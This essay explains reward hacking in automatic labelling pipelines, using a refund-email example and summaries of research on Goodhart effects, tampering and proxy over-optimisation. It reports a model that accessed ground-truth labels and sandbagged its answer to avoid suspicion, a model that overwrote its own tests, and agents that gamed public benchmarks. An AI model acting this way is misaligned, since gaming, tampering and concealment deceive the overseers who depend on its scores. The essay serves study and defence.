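# Reward hacking in systems that label their own data, and how label records can resist it

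## What a self-labelling system is and what its precision figures measure

A self-labelling system is software that labels data, selects the labels that pass some test of trustworthiness, and hands those on to be used as though they were true. A label might say that an email asks for a refund, or that a web page supports the claim that one company owns another. Organisations build such systems because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to work on "teacher-less training" in 1967 and lists Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth among its modern commercial forms.

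People who run such a system usually measure the quality of its labels by precision, the share of positive labels that are correct. If they also use the precision figure to make decisions, such as what to train the next model on or which version to release, the figure can rise while the labels stay the same or get worse.

### The parts of the pipeline

Suppose a company has received 10,000 emails and wants to find the ones that ask for a refund. Those emails are the positives and the rest are negatives. Each email is in fact one or the other, but somebody has to read it to find out which.

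The labeller is the automated system that proposes labels. Here it is a language model that reads each email and proposes "positive" or "negative", usually with a confidence score. Its output is a proxy label, which is used in place of the truth because the truth is hard to obtain or unavailable. A reference label comes from a source independent of the system, such as two trained clerks who cannot see the model's answer, and is treated as the best available evidence of the truth. It can still be wrong, because clerks make mistakes too.

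The gate is the rule that decides which proposed labels to promote. The simplest gate is a confidence threshold. Promotion gives a label trusted status, after which the company may train on it, issue a refund because of it, or include it in a report. The developers of NELL, a system that extracted knowledge from web pages, also spoke of "promoted" beliefs. The ledger is the record of every proposed label, its changes of status and its audit results. One entry might read: email 4,817, proposed positive on 3 March with confidence 0.93, promoted on 4 March, drawn for audit on 10 March, reference label negative, promotion withdrawn. An audit sample is a set of items drawn at random, with known probabilities, and sent out for reference labels.

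The systems that Vishwakarma and colleagues analyse follow this pattern. Humans label a small random batch of items, and a model trains on it. Humans also label a separate random sample, the validation data. The program looks for the lowest confidence threshold at which the model's estimated error on that sample, plus a safety margin, stays within a limit the operator set in advance. It ignores any threshold that too few validation items clear. Every item above the chosen threshold gets a machine label and leaves the pool, humans label some of what remains, and the cycle repeats. This can work even with a weak model. On a toy problem with two concentric rings of points, where the best straight line is wrong half the time, the procedure labelled nearly every point with less than 1% error. However, in the paper's analysis, the amount of validation data that suffices grows with the inverse square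 of the tolerated error, so halving the tolerance means roughly four times as many human labels.

In that algorithm the machine labels never enter the training set. Many other systems do train on their machine labels, and a model's own output is called a pseudo-label when it is used this way. A related method, the majority-vote reward, rewards each sampled answer that agrees with the model's most frequent answer. A judge is a language model that grades outputs or assigns labels. Evaluation becomes circular when a system is graded by a signal that it already uses or that its engineers fitted it to. For example, if the gate promotes whatever a certain judge approves, and the company then uses the same judge to estimate what share of the promoted labels is right, the estimate will be close to 100% regardless of how many are actually right.

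### The 10,000 emails, counted

Of the 10,000 emails, 2,000 ask for a refund. The labeller marks 2,500 as positive, and the gate promotes 1,000 of those labels.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked positive and promoted | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Marked positive, not promoted | 800 | 700 | 1,500 |
| Marked negative | 250 | 7,250 | 7,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

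Four figures follow from the table:

- Raw precision = correct positive labels ÷ all positive labels proposed = 1,750 ÷ 2,500 = 70%
- Promoted precision = correct promoted labels ÷ all promoted labels = 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95%
- Recall = correct positive labels ÷ all truly positive items = 1,750 ÷ 2,000 = 87.5%
- Promoted recall = correct promoted labels ÷ all truly positive items = 950 ÷ 2,000 = 47.5%

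"Raw precision" and "promoted precision" are nonstandard terms for ordinary precision computed over different sets of labels. The gap between 70% and 95% is a legitimate result of the gate, which held back 700 wrong labels along with 800 correct ones. A company that pays out refunds automatically might well accept losing those correct labels to keep out the wrong ones.

Both recall figures divide by 2,000, a number that the customers fixed when they wrote their emails. Raw precision divides by the number of emails the labeller marked positive, and promoted precision divides by the number of labels the gate promoted. The system therefore controls the denominator of each precision figure and influences the numerator. If the labeller marks fewer emails positive, or the gate promotes fewer labels, the corresponding precision figure is measured on a smaller set.

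Both precision figures also leave out the 250 refund requests that the labeller marked negative. If there were 1,250 of them instead, so that 3,000 of the 10,000 emails asked for refunds, raw precision would still be 70% and promoted precision still 95%, but recall would drop to about 58% and promoted recall to about 32%. Somebody would have to read emails marked negative to notice the difference, and in the original example only one in thirty of those is a miss. Recall therefore takes more work to estimate than precision, which is probably part of why precision is often reported without it.

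Vishwakarma and colleagues also use coverage, the share of all items that the machine labels, right or wrong. Coverage does not measure how many refund requests the machine missed either. If only promoted labels count, coverage in the example is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%, and it would still be 10% if the number of missed refund requests rose fivefold.

All these percentages are calculated from the columns for the truth, which nobody has in full. A company therefore has only estimates, and their quality depends on who supplied the reference labels and how they chose the items to check. A report of "95% promoted precision" might be based on an audit sample or on the circular judge described above, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

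### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means raising a measured reward or score in a way that does not serve, or harms, the purpose the score stands for. The phrase comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, but it applies to any measured objective. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, includes several mechanisms under the term: exploiting the errors of a learned reward, exploiting the visible cases in a test suite, manipulating the environment in which code runs, and under-investing in qualities that nobody measures. The last requires no trick, and the missed refund requests are an example of such a quality. Tampering is a narrower term for raising a score by changing the process that computes or records it, instead of the work being scored. For example, one test compared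 a program's output with a file of expected output, and GenProg, an automatic bug-fixing program, got past it by deleting the file. In a labelling pipeline, the equivalent might be deleting a failed audit result from the ledger.

Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures chosen as targets. That year the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central-banking blog, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical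 observation. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, recast it as a claim about measures, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the popular form in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) observes that later writers have read the law more widely than its original wording. The difference matters for labels because Goodhart's wording is about a relationship that can be checked, such as whether a confidence score above 0.9 still goes with a correct label, while the popular version is about the measure as a whole and doesn't indicate what to check.

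### How a figure acts on a system without wishes

A labeller's precision figure can shape its behaviour even though the labeller has no stake in it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines incentives without reference to wishes. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would increase measured performance. Separately, the incentive is "revealed" if a particular learning procedure would find the behaviour, and "pursued" if the resulting system does it. Defining incentives by measured performance covers four ways a figure can affect behaviour: training on the figure, choosing between versions by it, engineers tuning the system to it, and an agent planning to raise it.

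Training is the most direct way reward hacking arises. The procedure scores the model's outputs and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the labeller earns a reward for each label that passes a check, training strengthens whatever got the label past the check, whether that was careful reading or a habit of marking only emails with "refund" in the subject line. This can happen even if the model has no concept of reward, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this suggestive, which seems right for one pair of models under one protocol.

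Choosing the version with the best precision figure inflates that figure, even when no version has learned anything from it. Suppose engineers build ten labellers, each with a true promoted precision of 90%, and check 100 promoted labels from each. The results will vary by chance, and the best of the ten will on average show about 94%. If the company releases that one and quotes its score, it overstates precision by about four points without lying. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, report a larger case on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by users' votes. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, under a policy that let certain companies publish only their best result. (Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same site, and the paper discloses this.) An outsider cannot simply subtract the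 bias. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) points out that the number of hidden variants is unknown, and that the right correction also depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated.

Selecting the best-scoring systems can favour a behaviour as well as a lucky result. Krueger and colleagues built a small prediction task with two ways of doing well. The intended way was to predict two random quantities as accurately as possible. The other was to give a worse prediction for one quantity, which made the other quantity less variable and so easier to predict later. Learners trained with ordinary gradient updates, which respond only to the current error, did not use the second way. When the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies from the best-scoring fifth, the learners often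 did use it, even though the measure of performance was the same. A team that retrains its labeller every month and keeps whichever version scores best is running an outer loop of this kind by hand. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) describes a similar process among researchers, in which poor methods spread because they lead to publication, without anyone having to scheme or cheat.

A precision figure can shape a labeller that has no wishes of its own, because engineers who want a good figure choose the model, write the prompt and set the threshold, then adjust them after checking the precision. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices can change research findings. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and a range of prompts, and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting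 13 million labels. Where no real effect existed, some combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one for 94.4% of the hypotheses. Even without bad intent, ordinary research practice with the strongest models they tested led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses. These percentages count wrong statistical conclusions and can't be converted into points of precision, but they suggest that a team that wants one result and can try many reasonable-looking settings would very likely find a setting that produces it. Goodhart noticed a related pressure on central banks and regulators, who benefit from showing that they met the targets they set and so may overlook manipulation. A team that both runs the labeller and answers for its precision target is in much the same position.

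An agent that plans can raise the figure on purpose. Højmark and colleagues, who work at the AI safety group Apollo Research and at OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to spot because it behaves like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, one set implying that the grader rewards finishing the task and the other that it rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a task that forced a choice between finishing and keeping a promise. With a late checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3 model, the copy taught that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy taught that it rewards honesty did so 9% of the time. For an earlier checkpoint,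 the figures were 40% and 24%. The checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a released model would game a gate. The growth of the gap from 16 to 78 points is more informative, because it suggests that training on a score can itself produce a model that takes the scorer into account.

Højmark and colleagues cite a case closer to labelling from Anthropic's system card for its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the ground-truth labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A reviewer who watched only for implausibly high scores would have accepted that solution.

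## When optimising a proxy corrupts it

A gate's precision figure can be accurate in January and misleading by June just because the team has spent the months since trying to raise it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a Goodhart effect, in which optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They describe four types (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and note that these often occur together. Telling them apart helps because they need different remedies. For example, a larger test sample reduces the effect of luck but does not prevent fraud.

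### Four ways a proxy can fail

In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest score also selects for luck, as with the best of the ten labellers earlier. Luck inflates the top score more when there are more candidates. If a team tests 20 gates, all with a true promoted precision of 90%, on separate random samples of 100 promoted labels, most will score between 87% and 93%, but the best will score about 95% on average. Each gate has about a 6% chance of scoring 95% or higher, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is roughly 70%. Testing each gate on 1,000 labels would lower the average best score to just under 92%. The team could also retest the winner on new items, where it would score 90% on average.

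Manheim and Garrabrant model the measured score as the goal plus random noise, and they say that this kind of failure "cannot be avoided". *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" Both are right. An inexact score will tend to overstate the winner, but a team can estimate by how much and correct for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where the goal G and the noise Z are independent and normally distributed. If Z averages zero, a measured score m implies an expected true value of

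mean(G) + (m − mean(G)) × Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(Z)).

The 20 gates all have the same true precision, so Var(G) is zero and the best estimate for the winner is 90%, whatever it scored. If true precision varied between gates with a standard deviation of 3 points, about the same as the sampling noise, a gate that scored 96% would have an expected true precision of 93%. The correction pulls every score towards the average without changing the order, so the top scorer is still the best choice. Luck inflates the winner's score but doesn't make the labels worse. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The objection is fair, because picking the top scorer doesn't change the relationship between score and true precision.

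Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Suppose a labeller has learned from ordinary emails that the more often the word "refund" appears, the more likely the email is to ask for one. That was true of emails with one to four mentions. When the team raises the threshold, the top of the list fills up with shops' terms and conditions, which mention refunds twenty times without asking for one. Here the labeller learned too simple a rule from too narrow a range. In other cases the relationship itself changes past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, a labelling program might return a confidence of 1.0 whenever it fails to read an attachment. More test data from ordinary emails wouldn't reveal either kind of fault. *Embedded Agency* compares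 the extremal case to extrapolation and describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional one.

In causal Goodhart, the team's own action changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Customers who want a refund tend to look up their order number first, so emails that contain one are mostly refund requests, and a gate could reasonably promote them. Then the company makes the order number a required field on its contact form. Every email now contains one, including complaints about late parcels, so the gate promotes them all, even though nobody has cheated and the labeller hasn't changed. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to a team that fully understands the relationships.

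Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. Fraudsters who want payouts might learn which wording the gate promotes and copy it. In other cases the organisation itself creates the motive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A contractor paid for each promoted label could send in easy, invented emails from private accounts and label them correctly. Promoted precision would rise and all the new labels would be correct, but the company would learn nothing about its customers. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* calls "adversarial" too broad to be a useful category. The category does describe who is responsible more than how the measure failed, because an adversary can work through any of the other three mechanisms.

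### Does every proxy fail under enough optimisation?

People often treat it as a law that any proxy fails if you optimise it hard enough. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The proxy is imperfect, so it differs from the goal for at least some behaviour.
2. Some of these differences reverse a ranking: one behaviour scores higher than another but serves the goal less well.
3. With enough optimisation, the system will move towards behaviours of this kind.
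4. From then on, the harm they do exceeds any further gain.

If all four hold, optimising past some point makes the outcome worse. Imperfect proxy labels don't always cause this reversal. For example, a confidence score that is always five points too high still ranks every label correctly.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when reversals must exist. In their setting a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Take two reward functions, a proxy and the truth, with averages J₁ and J₂. They are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

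J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward, though it may leave it unchanged.

Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it. That proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. It then ranks a robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, which earns 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward, above one that always cleans the kitchen, which earns 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true reward.

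According to the paper's abstract, the general result is that over all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose at random, two reward functions "can only be unhackable if one of them is constant". The theorem also allows the case in which the two rank all policies identically. Neither case offers an easier substitute for the true reward, because a constant reward gives no guidance and a proxy with an identical ranking is as hard to get right as the true reward.

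The proof relies on a policy's average reward being a weighted sum, in which the reward for each action in each situation is multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action there. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are those counts. Policies with equal proxy reward lie on the same flat sheet, and the sheets for different proxy rewards are parallel. The same is true of true reward. If the two sets of sheets are at an angle to each other, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other. No such change exists only if the two sets line up, and then both rewards rank policies the same way.

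### What changes when the set of policies is smaller

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that come close to the best possible proxy reward, or only policies that hardly ever act at random, because both sets leave room for a small step in any direction.

For any finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement: the policies' counts must not all lie on a single line.) The proof gradually changes the true reward until it is about to reverse the ranking of two policies. At that point the two policies tie, and the changed reward function is an unhackable proxy because it treats them as equal but doesn't reverse any ranking. The theorem doesn't show that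 the proxy a team already uses is unhackable.

The number of policies on the list also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable relative to only two policies, the one the designers started from and the one that is optimal under the repaired proxy. This is a useful guarantee about the end result, but it doesn't cover the policies that training might pass through or stop at on the way.

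A labelling team choosing among ten frozen gates can use reference labels to estimate how well each one performs, and check whether ranking them by precision puts any pair in the wrong order. Training a labeller adjusts millions of weights continuously, so no one can check every version it could become. The theorem doesn't strictly cover precision, which is a ratio and not a weighted sum. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reaches the same result by a more general argument that also works for a ratio. It shows that a reversal exists if some small change to a policy raises one measure and lowers the other.

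Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking". One reason is that the definition counts policies that no optimiser is likely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change along the way, but the definition counts a policy that does, because it would earn a low proxy reward and a very high true one. Their work therefore strongly supports the premise that reversals exist, but hardly supports the premise that optimisation will reach them.

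### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far optimisation can go before the true reward falls. They studied reward models, which are neural networks that learn from comparisons to score answers as a person would. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and treated its preferences as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

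They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the program adjusts the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the outputs had moved from those of the starting model. Their distance, d, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, closely followed these curves:

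- Best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Roughly, α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β how quickly the gains wear off. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. With best-of-n sampling, the peak comes at d = α ÷ 2β, and at twice that distance the true score is back where it started. The proxy score keeps climbing, so someone who watched only the proxy would miss the decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

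Larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more comparisons, held up better under optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Penalising distance from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the true score at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

If the proxy had been the truth plus independent normal noise, the true score would have kept rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Because it fell instead, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the drop to extremal Goodhart, in which answers drift away from anything the proxy had learned to judge. They also calculate that if a team trained a new proxy on fresh labels at regular intervals, with k rounds over the same total distance d, the true score would end up higher by β × d × log k, assuming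 that α and β stay the same. The part of the gap between the proxy and true scores that is due to noise would remain.

These experiments date from 2022 and used models from the GPT-3 family, so the exact curves are mainly of historical interest. The researchers didn't expect adversarial Goodhart, because their models weren't capable of it, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that were. Claude Mythos, which hid its access to the true labels by submitting a worse answer, looks like such a model.

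Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain why the curves have this shape. They study methods that choose among a model's answers without changing the model, such as best-of-n sampling. They compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. The 20 gates show the same effect, with gates in place of bidders. For a broad class of these methods, they prove that the expected true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so it either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

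The paper calls this theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but that overstates it, since a steady rise is one of the four outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice because it means there is at most one peak to look for. The paper calls this peak the hacking threshold and presents an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds it from a set of proxy scores and true scores. A team using HedgeTune on a gate would therefore still need reference labels. The paper also recommends a softer form of selection that usually, but not always, picks the top-scoring answer. This loses some of the proxy's useful guidance but reduces exposure to its mistakes.

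### Gaming and tampering

In the cases so far, the scoring process worked as built but the score was misleading. A system can also interfere with the scoring process itself. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes both problems with one model. Every state of the world has a true reward, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which a corruption function computes from the true one. The two rewards are equal in most states but differ in some, and the agent gets no signal indicating which.

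In one example, a boat in a racing game scored highly by circling a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making the sensor read the maximum. An agent might also take over the channel that delivers its reward, which researchers call wireheading. The boat was gaming its reward, because the game added up the points correctly but they were a bad measure of racing. Wireheading is tampering, and so is standing in the shower if the robot stays there for the reading. A labeller that marks only emails with "refund" in the subject line is gaming its check, like the boat.

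Skalse and colleagues consider the line between gaming and tampering somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other behaviour. The distinction is still useful when deciding what to fix, since a better measure would help against gaming, while tampering calls for limits on who can change the scores.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that an agent can't solve this problem by reasoning alone. If any true reward function and any corruption are possible, then every world has a mirror world in which each true reward r, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 1 − r, and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent sees the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and any true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. The robot can't tell from this data whether the shower reward or the cake-baking reward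 is false. Similarly, a labeller that sees only "check passed" can't tell whether the check is wrong.

To avoid this, we can assume or arrange that some states are safe, meaning that their reward is certainly correct, and that only a limited number of others are corrupt. In a labelling pipeline, items with reference labels that the labeller can't change could serve as the safe states. Even with such limits, agents that tried to allow for the corruption in their reasoning could still do almost as badly as possible. Richer data helped more, particularly when the agent could learn about the reward in one state while it was in another, an idea related to decoupled approval. Choosing at random among the high-scoring options also helped in some cases, provided good states far outnumbered corrupt ones.

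### Three coding experiments

Programming is convenient for studying reward hacking because researchers can keep some tests hidden and compare the results. In one recent experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve LeetCode programming problems. The grading program called a function named run_tests, and the researchers deliberately left a loophole that let the model's answer replace this function with its own version. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole. Before this training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole 0.09% of the time. In every run, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After training, 79% of its answers to evaluation problems failed the real tests and passed only its own. Another 14% were correct but still tried to replace the tests. A model trained without the loophole did almost none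 of this.

This is tampering by the definitions above, although it takes no elaborate plan. Some of the replacement functions just returned without checking anything. The researchers also tried to catch the exploit with a monitor. When the monitor was always right, penalising each flagged answer brought the rate down to about 0%, while discarding flagged answers left it at 0.9%. Discarding them didn't discourage correct answers that also replaced the tests, and these kept becoming more common. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the penalty still left an average rate of 15%. The experiment shows how quickly such a habit can develop, but it used one small model, one built-in loophole and three runs per condition, so it doesn't measure how common the habit is.

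*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* follows thousands of attempts by agents to improve code step by step, using three frontier models in five configurations. The agents could see their results on a public set of tasks but not on a hidden set. On KernelBench, where agents try to speed up code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the public score without improving results on the hidden tasks. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the share was 46.8%. The share grew with the number of steps, from 26.4% after 10 to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agents to review their own work cut the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it made no consistent difference on ALE-Bench and sometimes made matters worse.

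These percentages include more than deliberate exploits. An agent that tries many small changes and keeps the one with the best public score will sometimes keep one that scored well by luck, just as the team with 20 gates did. Someone who relies on the public score makes the same error either way, but luck and deliberate exploits need different remedies.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has a similar difficulty separating gaming from lack of skill. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to a whole operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. Nearly all agents got close to full marks on the visible tests, but the gap between the two scores grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent was plainly gaming the tests when it wrote a 2,900-line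 "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. But weaker models had larger gaps, and some of that may be lack of skill, because a model that can build each part but can't make the parts work together would fail the hidden tests without exploiting anything.

### Why proxies often work anyway

Optimising a proxy does not always corrupt it, and automatic labelling is often worthwhile. The gate in the refund example raised precision from 70% to 95% by withholding labels that were mostly less reliable. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true score rose before it fell, so some optimisation against an imperfect proxy was better than none. Selection by score can even coincide with less hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrote their own software, with versions kept or discarded according to a numerical grade.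 On 38 test cases of a kind not used in the selection, later versions hacked less than earlier ones. The paper's evidence could not show which of the rewrites caused the improvement.

The harm from optimising a proxy depends largely on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus an error. When the errors follow a normal distribution, the effect of optimising is weak. When very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, the highest scores come mostly from error, and among them a higher score can mean a worse result. Confidence scores that are each a little off are therefore much less dangerous than scores that are nearly always right but jump to the maximum when a file fails to load. An average error rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a team has to check the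 top-scoring labels separately to tell which one it has.

How hard the team selects, and from what, also matters. Picking the best of three gates inflates the winner's score far less than picking the best of 300, and a short list of frozen gates is easier to check than a labeller still in training. The items should resemble those on which the team tested the proxy, since a score that works for ordinary emails may not work for contracts. A proxy can also safely leave some things out. In the cleaning robot example, Skalse and colleagues say it can ignore some rooms as long as those rooms together matter less than any single room it counts. By that standard, a refund labeller could safely ignore a few rare kinds of request, but not a language that a third of the customers write in.

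Finally, the labeller must not be able to change its own score, and the people involved should have little to gain from a false one. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, with some care, reward hacking had "usually been avoidable in practice". This is less reassuring today because agents now write and run code in the same environment as their tests, and the 4-billion-parameter model that replaced its own tests learned to do so in fewer than 100 training steps.

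## How raw and promoted precision can rise without better labels

A team can raise both precision figures without improving the labeller. In the refund example, raw precision starts at 70% (1,750 of 2,500 labels) and promoted precision at 95% (950 of 1,000). There are 2,000 real refund requests. At least five changes would raise one or both figures in this way.

### Five moves on the 10,000 emails

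**The team can tighten the gate.** Suppose it raises the confidence threshold until only 200 labels pass, and 198 of them are correct. Promoted precision rises to 99%, but promoted recall drops from 47.5% to 9.9%. Raw precision stays at 70%, because the labeller still proposes the same labels. Another model trained on the promoted labels may perform worse. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* compared confidence thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for machine labels on images.

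The strictest threshold did worst on every measure except label precision. The paper (2025) found that label recall was the best single predictor of how well models trained on the labels performed.

**Proposing fewer labels.** The engineers could change the prompt so that the labeller marks an email positive only when it is very confident. Suppose this leaves exactly the 1,000 labels that the gate would have promoted. Raw precision rises from 70% to 95% and raw recall falls from 87.5% to 47.5%, while promoted precision and promoted recall stay the same. A clerk who used to work through the unpromoted labels by hand no longer sees the 700 false alarms or the 800 real requests among them.

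**Adding easy items** can raise both raw and promoted precision. Suppose 1,000 near-copies of one plainly worded refund request enter the pool, perhaps because the company counts every automatic resend as a new email. The labeller marks them all correctly, and raw precision becomes 2,750 ÷ 3,500, or 78.6%. If the gate promotes them all, promoted precision rises to 97.5%. Recall also rises, to 91.7%, because the copies count as real requests that the labeller found. The results on the original 10,000 emails have not changed, but a reader would discover this only by counting all the copies as one email. Meta's *Proactive rate*, a page about one of Facebook's moderation figures, describes a similar effect. If spammers shared 10 million posts with the same malicious link and Facebook's software caught the link before any user reported it, the figure would rise during the attack and fall afterwards,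 even with no change in the software.

**Deleting known errors** raises both figures. If a check finds 30 of the 50 wrong promoted labels and someone deletes them from the ledger, promoted precision becomes 950 ÷ 970, or 97.9%, and raw precision rises slightly to 70.9%. Withdrawing wrong labels is good practice, and 97.9% of the labels still in use are correct, but the new figure hides the fact that the gate was wrong about 50 labels in 1,000. The distortion is worse if the check covers only a sample. In a random sample of 200 promoted labels, reviewers would find about 10 errors. Once someone deletes these, the sample shows 190 correct labels out of 190, or 100%, while the 800 unchecked labels still contain about 40 errors. If the ledger kept withdrawn labels, a reader could work out the gate's original error rate.

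**Reviewers can loosen the definition of "correct".** Suppose they begin to accept any email that asks how refunds work. If 20 of the 50 promoted errors and 280 of the 700 unpromoted ones are such emails, promoted precision rises to 97% and raw precision to 82%, although every label is the same as before. A more lenient grader could have the same effect even if the written definition stayed the same. The change would show up in recall only if someone also applied the new definition to the emails marked negative. If 700 of those now count as positive, there are 3,000 positives and recall falls to 68.3%.

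A vague definition makes it easy to do this by accident. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, traces frequent errors to category boundaries that nobody had specified. Models trained on the collection learn the mistaken convention and assign high confidence to the wrong labels, so software that looks for disagreement between model and label can't establish the error rate.

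The table assumes that the gate promotes all the near-copies and that reviewers apply the looser definition to every email.

| Change | Raw precision | Promoted precision | Recall | Promoted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 95% | 87.5% | 47.5% |
| Tighten the gate | 70% | 99% | 87.5% | 9.9% |
| Propose fewer labels | 95% | 95% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Add near-copies | 78.6% | 97.5% | 91.7% | 65% |
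| Delete known errors | 70.9% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 47.5% |
| Loosen the definition | 82% | 97% | 68.3% | 32.3% |

Tightening the gate affects only promoted precision, while proposing fewer labels affects only raw precision. Near-copies, deletions and a looser definition affect both. Publishing both figures helps somewhat, because a reader who sees 70% raw precision beside 99% promoted precision can suspect that the gate is holding a lot back. But if the team has the labeller propose only the 200 safest labels and the gate promote them all, both figures are 99% even though the system finds fewer than one refund request in ten.

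Publishing the number of labels behind each figure would also help, but a reader who sees "200 labels" still can't tell whether customers sent 210 requests or 2,000. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of recall, which near-copies and changes of definition can also distort.

### When a stricter gate counts as gaming

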